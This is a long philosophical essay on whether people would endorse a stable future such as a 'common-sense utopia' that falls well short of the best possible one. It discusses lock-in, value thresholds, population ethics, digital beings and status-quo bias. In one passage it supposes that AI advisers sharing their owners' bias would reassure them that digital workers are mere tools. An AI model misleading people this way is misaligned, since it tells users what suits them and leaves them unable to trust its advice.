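# Whether people would endorse a stable but imperfect future

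## Which futures, whose endorsement, and what kind

A civilisation could settle for a very long time into a condition that is good in many ways but well short of the best it could have reached. The question of whether people would endorse such a future draws on research about humanity's long-run prospects, theories that tie value to what better-informed people would want, and older debates about autonomy and about preferences that adapt to circumstance. The answer depends on who is judging, and one group's approval may count for much less than another's.

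*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a useful test case, a future it calls common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that harms nobody, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

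Suppose this society lasts a million years and has one serious flaw, which the word "almost" allows for. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a broadly liberal society could mistakenly ban the most valuable goods, perhaps because people regard them as unnatural or as a threat to order, much as nearly every country today bans most recreational drugs. Say an early generation banned a kind of experience that would have been by far the best thing in most people's lives. Nobody misses it or campaigns for it, and the society loses more than half of the value it could have had because of the ban.

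### Trajectory, stability and lock-in

A trajectory is the course a civilisation takes over the very long run, including its institutions and values. It can be pictured as a path through a space of possible conditions, with dimensions such as technology, coordination and wisdom. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, prefers a single curve. Its height at time t, v(t), is the value of humanity at that moment. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve, which equals the average height multiplied by the duration.

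Ord puts the lifespan of a typical species at roughly a million years, and ours has existed for about 300,000. On his curve, the test case is a long plateau. If the ban holds the plateau at 40% of the height it would otherwise have had, the million years contain only as much value as 400,000 years without the ban, even though the curve never drops. Ord acknowledges that the method requires value that can be added up across times, and that it leaves out any part of morality that does not reduce to value, such as personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. Someone might endorse or reject the test case on those grounds.

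A trajectory is stable if it tends to persist, or to return after a disturbance, whether or not anyone chose it. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines a related idea precisely. A persistent state is a set A of possible momentary states of the world such that, once the world is in A, the expected time it stays there is extremely long. A may contain many different states, so the world can change a great deal without leaving it. In the test case, science can advance and fashions can change, as long as the ban stays in place throughout.

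Lock-in is a condition in which institutions or values have become very hard to change for a very long time. However, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) treats as central a situation in which those in power could change course but never do. It therefore favours a definition from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who call a feature locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. On this definition, an event can lock in something that has not yet appeared. For example, which country comes to dominate the world might determine much about the far future, even if that country's government changes many times.

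The ban in the test case could persist because a constitution forbids anyone to repeal it, or because any majority could repeal it but no majority ever wants to. In the second case, the inhabitants' approval keeps the flaw in place, which is a reason for some care about counting that approval in the society's favour.

A series of workshops about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the board, considers which good stable states exist at all. The organisers of the first, held in July 2025, asked in *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* which positive equilibria are stable, "if any". The 2026 announcement of the same name, for the third workshop, again asked what good stable states people might hope to reach. After the first workshop, David Duvenaud, an organiser, said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud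 reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory on which human interests are respected after AGI.

### How far short is short

A future is imperfect relative to some standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the best feasible future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This is a future humanity has a small chance of achieving, rather than a merely conceivable paradise. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

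These percentages are defined using gambles. Extinction has the value 0 and a best feasible future has the value 1. A future has the value p if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. This method works only for moral views that rank every pair of prospects and do so consistently, which some reasonable views do not.

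Suppose, for simplicity, that the test case would be a best feasible future without the ban and has a value of 0.4 with it. It then falls short of the mostly-great mark, and by definition a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting the test case for certain. Many people will balk at this. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that futures below the mark can be truly wonderful in absolute terms, and that their thesis, that mostly-great futures are a narrow target, is not intuitively obvious once one sees what the numbers mean. A person who refuses the coin toss can deny that the ban loses as much value as 0.4 implies, or she can accept the figure and hold that the value of outcomes is not all that matters when deciding whether to keep a future.

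The utopia looks better by common-sense standards. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) says these standards put its value at a significant fraction of that of the best possible future. It appeals to the intuition that no future is good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. The intuition is hard to resist, but refusing the gamble commits someone only to the view that the utopia is worth at least a thousandth as much as the alternative. A future that had lost 99% of the achievable value would pass the same test.

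Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a rise from 10% to 20% is worth just as much as a rise from 45% to 55%, so crossing 50% adds no extra value.

### What endorsement is, and what resembles it

Endorsement is a considered judgement that an arrangement is good enough to keep. A person can endorse a future while believing that a better one was possible. Several other attitudes look much like endorsement to an observer.

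Contentment is how satisfied someone is. A woman in the test case may be happy every day and still conclude that the ban should end after a historian explains it to her. Her gloomy neighbour may think the constitution is as good as anyone can reasonably expect. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people could engineer their own and their children's preferences so that they are highly satisfied with tragically mediocre circumstances. These people would be content, but whether they also endorsed their circumstances would depend on whether they could still step back and judge them.

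Consent is permission, which someone gives at a particular time and could have withheld. A settlement's founder who needs somewhere to live may sign a charter she thinks is bad and start working to repeal it the next day. She has consented to the charter without endorsing it. Her great-grandchildren may come to endorse it even though nobody asked for their consent.

People are resigned when they disapprove of their situation but have stopped trying to change it. Forethought observes that most readers picture a future dictatorship like the one in Margaret Atwood's novel *The Handmaid's Tale*, where much of the populace secretly dislikes the regime. It thinks a dictatorship after AGI is far more likely to have a population that endorses the leader because someone designed them to. Neither country would have protests, so counting protests would not distinguish Atwood's resigned subjects from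 people designed to endorse their leader.

A weaker kind of endorsement is the absence of regret. Suppose a dancer loses her career to an injury, retrains as a doctor, and meets her husband at the hospital. Years later she does not wish the injury away, since nearly everything she loves came after it. But she would not call the injury a good thing, and she would not want it for her daughter. People in a flawed future may similarly be unable to wish it undone, because their friends and projects exist only there, without judging that the future is good enough to keep.

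The definition of endorsement sets no condition on where the judgement came from. If the dictator's designed subjects think hard about their regime and approve of it, they endorse it. How much their endorsement is worth is a separate question.

### Four judges and two questions

People today can compare the test case with their own world, which has war, poverty and factory farming. But their judgment is limited because they rely on a description of the test case, without having lived in it.

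Inhabitants are people born into the settled future. They know it intimately, but their wants may be adaptive preferences, meaning that they have come to want what they can have. Their values may also be reflectively stable, meaning that the values survive examination by the inhabitants' own standards. This is less reassuring if the standards and the values have the same origin.

Altered humans live through the transition, so they have seen both worlds, but their values change on the way. This may be value drift, a change that their earlier selves did not choose and might reject. If they then approve of the change because of the values it gave them, the process has produced its own endorsement, or self-ratification. This group may not die out within a century. Forethought suggests that future people may live indefinitely and may be able to choose precisely which beliefs and preferences to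 have, as when a religious zealot opts for unshakeable certainty in his faith. Some altered humans could therefore be alive to give their verdict throughout the million years.

An idealised self is the person someone would become after a specified improvement in information, reasoning or character. People today, the future's inhabitants and altered humans all have idealised selves, who might not all agree. Nobody can interview these idealised selves, so any claim about what they would endorse rests on a theory of what the improvement involves.

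We can ask whether each judge would endorse the future, and what would follow if they did. The table gives answers to the first question that each judge could reasonably reach about the test case. These answers are illustrations, not survey results.

| Judge | Possible verdict | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| People today | Divided | Some would take it at once over the present world; others object to any ban on a harmless good |
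| Inhabitants | Endorse | The ban seems to them ordinary decency, and life is excellent |
| Altered humans | Endorse | They remember opposing the ban and now find their old objections childish |
| Idealised selves | Reject | Having tried the banned experience, they know what everyone is missing |

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a future in which people own digital beings and treat them like any other software. These beings might not suffer at all and still be far worse off than they could have been. In this case, the digital beings bear the loss, while the happy citizens who approve of the arrangement benefit from it. Whether the inhabitants endorse this future would also depend heavily on whether the digital beings count as inhabitants.

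People's endorsement of a future might be evidence that the future is good, or part of what makes it good. It might give the people who live there a claim to be left alone. Or it might only help to predict that the future will last. For example, if a population was designed to approve of its regime, its approval is very poor evidence that the regime deserves to survive, even though it is excellent evidence that the regime will survive.

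### By whose standard

The test case is stipulated to have a serious flaw, and philosophers disagree about what could make that true. Moral realists think there is a standard of better and worse that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. By that standard, the test case can fall short even if all four judges approve of it, since all four can be wrong. A realist can still count the inhabitants' satisfied preferences as a real good. Realists who accept preference-satisfactionism, one of the main accounts of wellbeing, will do so, because they think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want.

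A subjectivist denies that any such independent standard exists. She thinks a future can only fall short by someone's standards, so the claim that it falls short is incomplete until one says whose. The ban involves no loss of value judged by the inhabitants' present attitudes, but a loss of more than half of all value judged by the attitudes they would have after trying the banned experience. So a subjectivist can also say that a universally popular future is badly flawed, provided she appeals to the attitudes people would have under better conditions rather than their present ones.

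Realists and subjectivists can both use the thresholds. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale scores a future relative to a particular way of valuing futures, so a realist will want the score under the correct one, while a subjectivist may find that the same future scores 0.4 on one person's values and 0.95 on another's. Differences that large would not be surprising, given how people judge the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill list moral outlooks on which today's world is already a catastrophe, for very different reasons: over 70 million abortions a year for one, millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases for another, and, for most religions, most of humanity following the wrong faith.

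The disagreement affects what an endorsement would show. For a realist, an endorsement is like testimony, and its weight depends on how the people giving it formed their opinions. A subjectivist thinks there is no fact about value beyond what the right judge endorses, so the endorsement can't be evidence of one, and the question becomes who the right judge is.

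## How a future can satisfy everyone in it and still fall short

The ban in the test case is a flaw by assumption. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that flaws of this size would be common even in rich, free and peaceful societies. They say that most past societies contained moral catastrophes that were hard to see at the time, and that abundance does not remove such flaws. A single serious flaw can also remove most of a future's value. They conclude that few of the futures humanity might reach are mostly great.

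That conclusion is conditional on people trying no harder than they do today to find and bring about the best outcomes, so it does not imply that humanity will miss them. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the series that contains the essay, makes a comparison with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but flying machines are common because engineers set out to build them.

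### Catastrophes that people live with

Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid social ranks. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that it was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims, that these arrangements were wrong, and that they arose from moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources. They use "moral catastrophe" to mean mainly a large loss of value, which need not involve widespread guilt, and they think the present qualifies. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and this suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries.

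This history is good evidence that societies overlook terrible things, but weaker evidence about contented societies. Slaves suffered even where they saw slavery as part of the natural order, and an observer could have discovered this by asking them how their lives felt. In common-sense utopia everyone is wonderfully happy, so asking the same question would reveal no harm. Factory farming is a closer parallel, since most consumers are at ease with it and the animals can't tell us how they feel, but the harm is still suffering. The argument depends on flaws that make a future much worse without hurting anyone in a position to notice.

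### What abundance leaves in place

Many people will doubt that there are such flaws. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "easygoing liberalism" for the view that what matters is essentially whether people get to live the lives they want, whatever those lives are. On this view, material abundance and individual freedom are roughly enough for a mostly-great future, and common-sense utopia has both. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply with a long list of errors that a rich and free society could still make, the most obvious of which is being too small.

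Common-sense utopia occupies a single solar system, while a galaxy full of flourishing people could be worth billions of times as much. The utopia's inhabitants have little reason to notice the shortfall, because a larger society would not make them better off, and the extra people it would have included never exist to object.

Whether a small population is a flaw in a future depends on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a fixed positive amount is subtracted from each person's wellbeing before summing, so lives below that level reduce the total. Suppose a society of 100 people with a wellbeing of 10 each could instead have had 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 2 each. The larger society is better on the total view, by 2,000 to 1,000,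 but with a critical level of 3 it scores −1,000 and the smaller one scores 700. The people in both societies may be glad to be alive, so asking them will not show which view is right.

Contented citizens could also go wrong in how they treat digital beings. These beings could come to vastly outnumber biological ones, and a mistake about them might then matter more than everything that happens to humans. Citizens could make such a mistake without causing any suffering. Switching off a digital being or heavily altering it may count as a death, and if death is bad in itself, this harm could occur on an enormous scale. Owning such a being might be wrong even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe the opposite error, in which a society gives digital beings full voting rights, they multiply faster than humans, and they soon control most of how the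 society runs. If something about human values is distinctively important, almost everything worthwhile may then disappear.

The citizens could easily miss the first error. Owners have an interest in believing that their digital workers are mere tools, and AI advisers trained with the same bias would reassure them. Workers who like their work would not complain.

A society could also have a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think wellbeing depends only on conscious experience. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Preference-satisfactionists think wellbeing is getting what one wants. Today the disagreement matters little in practice, because money, education and health usually make people better off according to all three theories.

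A civilisation that could design new kinds of mind would lose this protection. It might fill the future with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call happiness machines, which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. An objective-list theorist could say almost everything of value had been lost. If people instead led lives full of friendship, art and discovery, a hedonist could say they had wasted resources that would have supported far more bliss. Neither population would have an obvious reason to suspect a mistake, because the machines would feel wonderful and the people would have the lives they wanted.

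An easygoing liberal can reject some of these alleged flaws. If she cares only about how life goes for those who exist, she will deny that a small population is a flaw. She can let each person choose between bliss and friendship, but that doesn't settle which minds to create, since nobody can consult a mind that doesn't exist yet. Digital beings are the hardest case for her. If they count as people, a society that owns them and treats them however it likes seems to fail by her own standard. She could reply that they want the lives they have, but she would then have to say whether it matters that their designers made them want those lives.

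### Dystopias that people want

In an extreme case, a flaw that nobody minds could leave a future with almost no value. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world with civilisation intact but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value. He distinguishes three types, which the EA Forum's entry on dystopia explains by how many of their inhabitants want them.

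An undesired dystopia is one that nobody in it wants. An example in the entry, from the writer Scott Alexander, is a society where everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but it survives because none of them can safely be the first to stop. In an enforced dystopia, such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest. An honest secret ballot would expose both of these, but not a desired dystopia, which most or all of its members want.

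The entry's example of a desired dystopia comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People outsource more and more to digital copies of human minds or to AI agents, until these make up the whole of society. The result could be a world without consciousness, either because computers cannot support it or because competition favours minds without it. It may take less computation, for example, to represent an agent's goals explicitly than to steer it by pleasure and pain. The members of this society might build structures more intricate than any today, and insist that they are conscious and that their lives are worth living. But on many theories wellbeing requires consciousness, so nobody's life would go well or badly. Bostrom writes that "in a sense, this would be an uninhabited society." It is an extreme case of a desired dystopia, because all its members would say they approve of it even though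 none of them may be conscious.

The test case is far better than this. It would not be a dystopia by Ord's definition, because a world with 40% of the value of the best feasible future is neither terrible nor nearly worthless. The entry's looser definition, a civilisation devoid of most value, depends heavily on the moral theory used to judge value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might apply it to a permanent world in which everyone lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering might not consider even Bostrom's society a catastrophe, because nobody in it suffers.

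### Multiplying instead of adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could greatly reduce the value of a society that does everything else well, because value may behave like a product of many factors rather than a sum. A future of happy, free clones, for example, could fall far short because it lacks diversity. They compare this to an individual life. Someone with good health, money and relationships who suffers from severe depression is one problem away from an excellent life, but her overall wellbeing may be much closer to the average than to the best.

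Suppose ten factors matter, each scored between 0 and 1, and a society scores 0.9 on every one. Its average score is 0.9, but the product of its scores is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is below the 50% line for a mostly-great future. Seven factors would be enough for it to fall short. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many factors there are or how to score them. The result also assumes that the best feasible future scores close to 1 on every factor. If that future scored 0.95 on each of the ten, its product would be about 0.60. The first society would then have 58% of its value and would count as mostly great.

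In Moorhouse and MacAskill's version, each factor gets an independent random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and a future's score is the product of its factor scores. With five factors, the expected score is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which stands in here for the best feasible future, scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half of that (0.24).

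The paper also gives an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is about 0.02. If the low score is for the treatment of digital beings, and the citizens don't think digital beings matter, they will see five excellent scores and nothing to object to.

The calculation depends mostly on two assumptions, that the factors are independent and that they should be multiplied. A society wise enough to get population ethics right is probably also more likely to treat digital beings well, and if all five factors always rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the best. Multiplication is convincing for a factor that everything else depends on. On most views, for example, a vast population adds nothing if no one in it is conscious. Multiplication is less convincing for goods that can make up for one another.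 A society with slightly worse music has probably not lost the same proportion of the value of its friendships. The more factors can make up for one another, the less a single flaw reduces the value of the whole.

### A gamble that could beat a wonderful future

Defining these percentages by gambles requires a person's moral views to meet three conditions. She must rank every pair of prospects consistently. She must not consider any outcome so good or so bad that no probability could offset it. And if she prefers one prospect to another, she must still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone who meets these conditions ranks gambles as if each outcome had a number and a gamble's value were the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by probability.

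A near-best future is worth at least 0.9, so a gamble with a 60% chance of one and a 40% chance of extinction is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Any future below the mostly-great line is worth less than that. If many futures that seem wonderful are below the line, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, the uncomfortable result is that we should hope for the gamble rather than a guarantee of one of them.

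*How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, describes a starker choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of a best-case future and a nine-in-ten chance that humanity dies out within a few centuries. Moorhouse and MacAskill's intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, but they conclude that those intuitions are mistaken.

The intuition that a common-sense utopia is close to ideal might be wrong. People often think life would be nearly perfect if only they had some particular thing, then raise their expectations once they get it. If they judge societies the same way, common-sense utopia may look close to ideal partly because it is the next improvement they can see. This is a reason to distrust the intuition, although it doesn't show how far short the utopia falls.

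As a note in MacAskill's series points out, someone could refuse the gamble because they think it very wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people, yet still think it more valuable than the guarantee. However, some people will find that the guaranteed utopia still seems better when nobody has to choose and they only ask which prospect to hope for. If they are right, the utopia is worth more than a tenth of the best-case future, and any theory that gives it a tiny score must be false.

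### Theories with a ceiling

Such a future scores lowest on theories that are linear, meaning that achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available. Humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest unused would have one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future.

A large future could also fall short, because some uses of resources may do far more good than others. In a preliminary survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If experiences vary this much in value as well as intensity, banning just one kind could remove as much value as is lost in the test case.

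The natural way to escape these results is a bounded theory, on which value has a ceiling, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded theories don't help. Such a theory would help if common-sense utopia were already near the ceiling, because little would be left to lose. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, even a curve that eventually flattens out is almost straight, so for practical purposes value is linear again.

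A ceiling on the difference humanity makes is more promising, but the result depends on how the theory combines good things with bad. Under one simple function, x units of good are worth x/(1 + x), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and x units of bad are worth −x/(1 + x). Suppose one world has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and none of bad. If we apply the function to the goods and bads separately, the first world scores 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second scores 0.83. If we first subtract the bads from the goods, the first world has 9 net units and scores 0.90, which is higher than the second world's 0.83.

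A theory that sets separate limits on the value of goods and the disvalue of bads is extremely sensitive to small flaws. Suppose one common-sense utopia is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and that bads count as much as goods. If a civilisation spans all 10²² reachable stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to something bad, it contains a star system's worth of bads. That takes it halfway to the floor, so it achieves less than half of the possible value even with the goods at their maximum.

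Theories that weigh goods and bads together could count common-sense utopia as mostly great, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think these theories have serious problems. If galaxies of happiness exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would raise the whole from no better than extinction to mostly great. A theory that counts only the difference humanity makes can rank one prospect above another that is at least as likely to reach every level of total value, and more likely to reach some. And if value has no lower limit, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, which makes extinction look attractive.

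Moorhouse and MacAskill say the forgiving theories are only a small share of the possible views, but those theories can still deserve a good deal of confidence, especially when the alternatives have ugly implications too. On a linear theory, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to accept some strange results from a forgiving theory.

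Dividing one's confidence between theories does not settle the matter. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, a person gives a third of her confidence to an unbounded theory on which common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, and a third to each of two bounded theories on which it scores 0.8. The average is 0.533, just over the threshold for a mostly-great future. But this method assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same under each theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give more weight to the unbounded theory, though they do not argue for any strong conclusion.

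### Futures worse than extinction, and low scores that are not barren

Every factor in the product model is positive, so even the worst future it can represent is slightly better than extinction. But a civilisation that spread wild-animal suffering across the galaxy, or treated vast numbers of digital beings cruelly, could be much worse than extinction. Including such futures would not make great ones more common, so the main conclusion still holds. It would change the practical advice, because expanding a civilisation that does more harm than good makes things worse, whereas in the model a higher score on any factor always helps.

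MacAskill says his series focuses on making good futures better rather than avoiding futures with negative value, and he grants that preventing astronomical suffering may be the top priority on some values. In unpublished work, he estimates that suffering deserves roughly four to ten times as much weight as happiness. This counts in favour of a contented society with very little suffering, because trying to reach something better could lead to something far worse.

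Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The cautious one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The ambitious option is far worse than extinction if all theories assign the same difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future. It is far better than the cautious option if someone instead compares the theories pair by pair, looking for values they seem to share.

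A future with a tiny score can still be full of good lives. The hundred billion people in common-sense utopia are just as happy and free if it scores 0.0001. The low score means that there could have been far more value, and our own world with all its harms removed might score lower still. A person could therefore be delighted to live in a future that captures almost none of the achievable value, without being mistaken about her own life.

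The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* criticizes longtermism, the view that the long-run effects of our actions matter enormously. It says longtermists would judge a peaceful and ecologically balanced paradise on Earth to be a catastrophe on a par with nuclear war, even if it lasted hundreds of millions of years. That would be an absurd description of life in the paradise, but it is closer to the truth about how an unbounded linear theory ranks gambles. If extinction is worth 0, the best future 1 and the paradise 0.0001, extinction loses 0.0001 relative to the paradise, while settling for the paradise loses 0.9999 relative to the best future.

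## Whether people today would endorse an imperfect future

Most people alive now would probably take common-sense utopia over the world they have, even with the ban. It is harder to say how they would compare that utopia with a better future they could barely recognise. Suppose the best feasible future is populated by minds that merge and divide at will. They have no families, no nations and no music a human ear could follow, but their lives are far better than any human life. Nobody dies to make room for them. The last humans live long, happy lives and choose minds of this kind as their successors.

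Suppose also that either future is certain to arrive once people choose it, so a dislike of gambles like the earlier 60–40 one can't explain their choice. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, the alien future scores 1 and the test case 0.4. It is easy to imagine people choosing the test case anyway, and some philosophers have given reasons why that could be sensible.

### Keeping what already has value

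In *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011), the left-wing political philosopher G. A. Cohen argues for a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with an invented story in which Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use its rare material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. Everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better, but on Cohen's view we should still keep *David*, because someone who would swap it treats the statue as a mere container for beauty.

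In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the essay, Bader (2013) distinguishes three grounds for the bias. The first is personal value, which a thing has because of its relationship to someone, as a wedding dress does for the woman who wore it. The second is particular value, which a thing has as the specific valuable thing it is. The third is that we should accept some things as given instead of treating the whole world as material to shape.

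Common-sense utopia doesn't exist yet, so nobody can conserve it. But Cohen's argument supports it indirectly, because languages, religions, friendships and humanity itself would continue in it, while the alien future would replace nearly all of them. Cohen also asks whether he would want genetic manipulation to remove envy, and answers that he "would not want to eliminate all of our bad features". He suspects this is partly because they are part of what makes us the particular creatures we cherish.

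There is less reason to protect the ban. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without any expense or disruption. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because Britain drives on it now. Similarly, a person who loves the utopia could lift the ban and keep everything she loves about the utopia, unless the banned experience would draw people away from those things.

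Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can justify replacing something valuable, though we should still lament what we lose. In Bader's formulation, replacement is right only if y − x > Δ(x), where x is the intrinsic value of the existing thing, y is the intrinsic value of its replacement, and Δ(x) is the extra weight given to the existing thing. If the test case stands in for everything it would preserve, the gain from choosing the alien future is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The extra weight would have to be at least 0.6 to block the change, which is one and a half times the test case's value. On a theory on which the utopia is worth only 0.0001, the extra weight would have to be almost ten thousand times the utopia's value. Cohen's argument is therefore much better at defending a future that falls slightly short of the best possible one than a future that has lost most of the possible value.

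A conservative might fairly reply that the alien future should have scored below 1 because everything human is lost in it. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who judges acts by their consequences can treat historical significance as valuable in itself. But if the scores already include the value of our heritage, the conservative can't count that value again when comparing the scores.

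Bader also finds a puzzle about what happens after a replacement. Suppose a way of life is worth 40 and has an extra weight of 30. People could replace it with a good successor worth 60 or an excellent one worth 75. Only the excellent one improves on it by more than 30. Suppose they choose the good one by mistake. Once it exists, it gains its own extra weight, say 20, and the excellent successor beats it by only 15. They should now keep the good one, even though they should not have chosen it. On this version of conservatism, a civilisation that settled for too little would gain a real reason to stay there.

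Bader takes such results as evidence that Cohen shouldn't have put the bias on the same scale as other value. He suggests that existing things may instead have a status that we ought to respect. This would help someone who prefers the test case, because a gain of 0.6 does not automatically override a requirement to respect existing things. But she would then have to say when, if ever, a gain is large enough to override it.

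### Attachment to those who come after

Cohen's argument concerns things that exist, and most people in a million-year future do not exist yet. In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) explains why people today might still care about them. He thinks some of our strongest reasons for caring about them come from our existing attachments and a conservative disposition to sustain what we value. He groups these as reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity.

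Consider a woman who has spent thirty years compiling a dictionary of a small language. She loves humanity and wants it to survive. She has an interest in later generations existing, because her work would seem pointless without them. She values the language, and valuing it involves wanting it to last. She and her future readers also have a kind of reciprocal relationship, because they depend on her to pass the language on and she depends on them to make the effort worthwhile.

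As Greaves explains in a review of the book, Scheffler thinks the broadly utilitarian account misleadingly suggests that our reasons to care about future people are all reasons of moral duty, with sympathy as the motive. This matters for endorsement because only the best feasible future fully meets a duty to do as much good as possible, while the lexicographer's hopes can come true completely in the test case, where people still speak her language and read her dictionary. In the alien future, nobody speaks or reads at all. She need not be mistaken about value to hope for the test case.

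Her reasons don't settle what everyone should hope for. Scheffler himself leaves a role for beneficence, and her attachments don't include the people who would have had much better lives in another future. Other people are also attached to different things. Someone who cares above all about their religion may find a utopia in which it has died out almost as alien as the merging minds.

Scheffler also makes the stronger claim that the existence of future people matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. Hiller argues that Scheffler's reasoning is fallacious. The case for a modest future doesn't depend on this claim, since it only requires that people care about continuity to some degree.

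It is less clear how much continuity they need. Scheffler writes that what matters to us is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue". Crocker (2021) argues that we would and should care about our successors for Scheffler's reasons even if they came from us in some very unfamiliar way. If that is right, the lexicographer shouldn't reject the merging minds just because nobody gave birth to them. She might be quite content with a strange mind that loved her dictionary, but she would be troubled by a future in which nobody cared about anything she had cared about.

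### The reversal test

A sceptic will say that these arguments merely defend our liking for what we are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews evidence that people favour an option because it is the status quo. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, although random allocation should have left roughly half of them with the gift they liked less. In another study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had very reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the cheaper one. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

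Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. When someone thinks that changing some quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall, they ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. If she says yes, she must explain why the present level can't be improved on. If she can't, we have reason to suspect the bias. The test works because, when a quantity has a wide range of possible values, few of them are local optima, meaning points from which a small move either way makes things worse, so it would be a surprising coincidence if we were already at one.

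To apply the test to the ban, we can ask someone who opposes lifting it whether the utopia would be better with a second ban, such as one on music. Almost everyone will say no, and they then have to explain why one such ban is better than either none or two. The same question applies to the utopia's other features, because it is roughly today's humanity with the harms removed. For example, anyone who thinks its people should be neither more nor less clever than we are should explain why evolution would have produced the ideal level of intelligence.

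One possible explanation is the disruption of changing. Bostrom and Ord accept that this can outweigh the benefits of a change, as might happen if the United States switched to metric units. But a transition happens once, and the benefits in this case could last a million years. Another possible explanation they discuss is risk, which is an excellent reason for caution in real life but doesn't apply here because both futures are stipulated to be certain.

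A better explanation comes from person-affecting ethics. On one such view, we should benefit people who exist or will exist whatever we decide, but we have no general reason to create new people just because their lives would be very good. Neither the merging minds nor the utopia's inhabitants would be worse off if nobody created them, so this view doesn't favour either future. It removes a reason for choosing the alien future and leaves the attachments of people today to decide between the two.

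Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wider interval is more likely to contain a local optimum. The change from human beings to merging minds is about as large as a change could be. A person can therefore accept that the test counts against the ban and still doubt that it counts against her preference for a human future.

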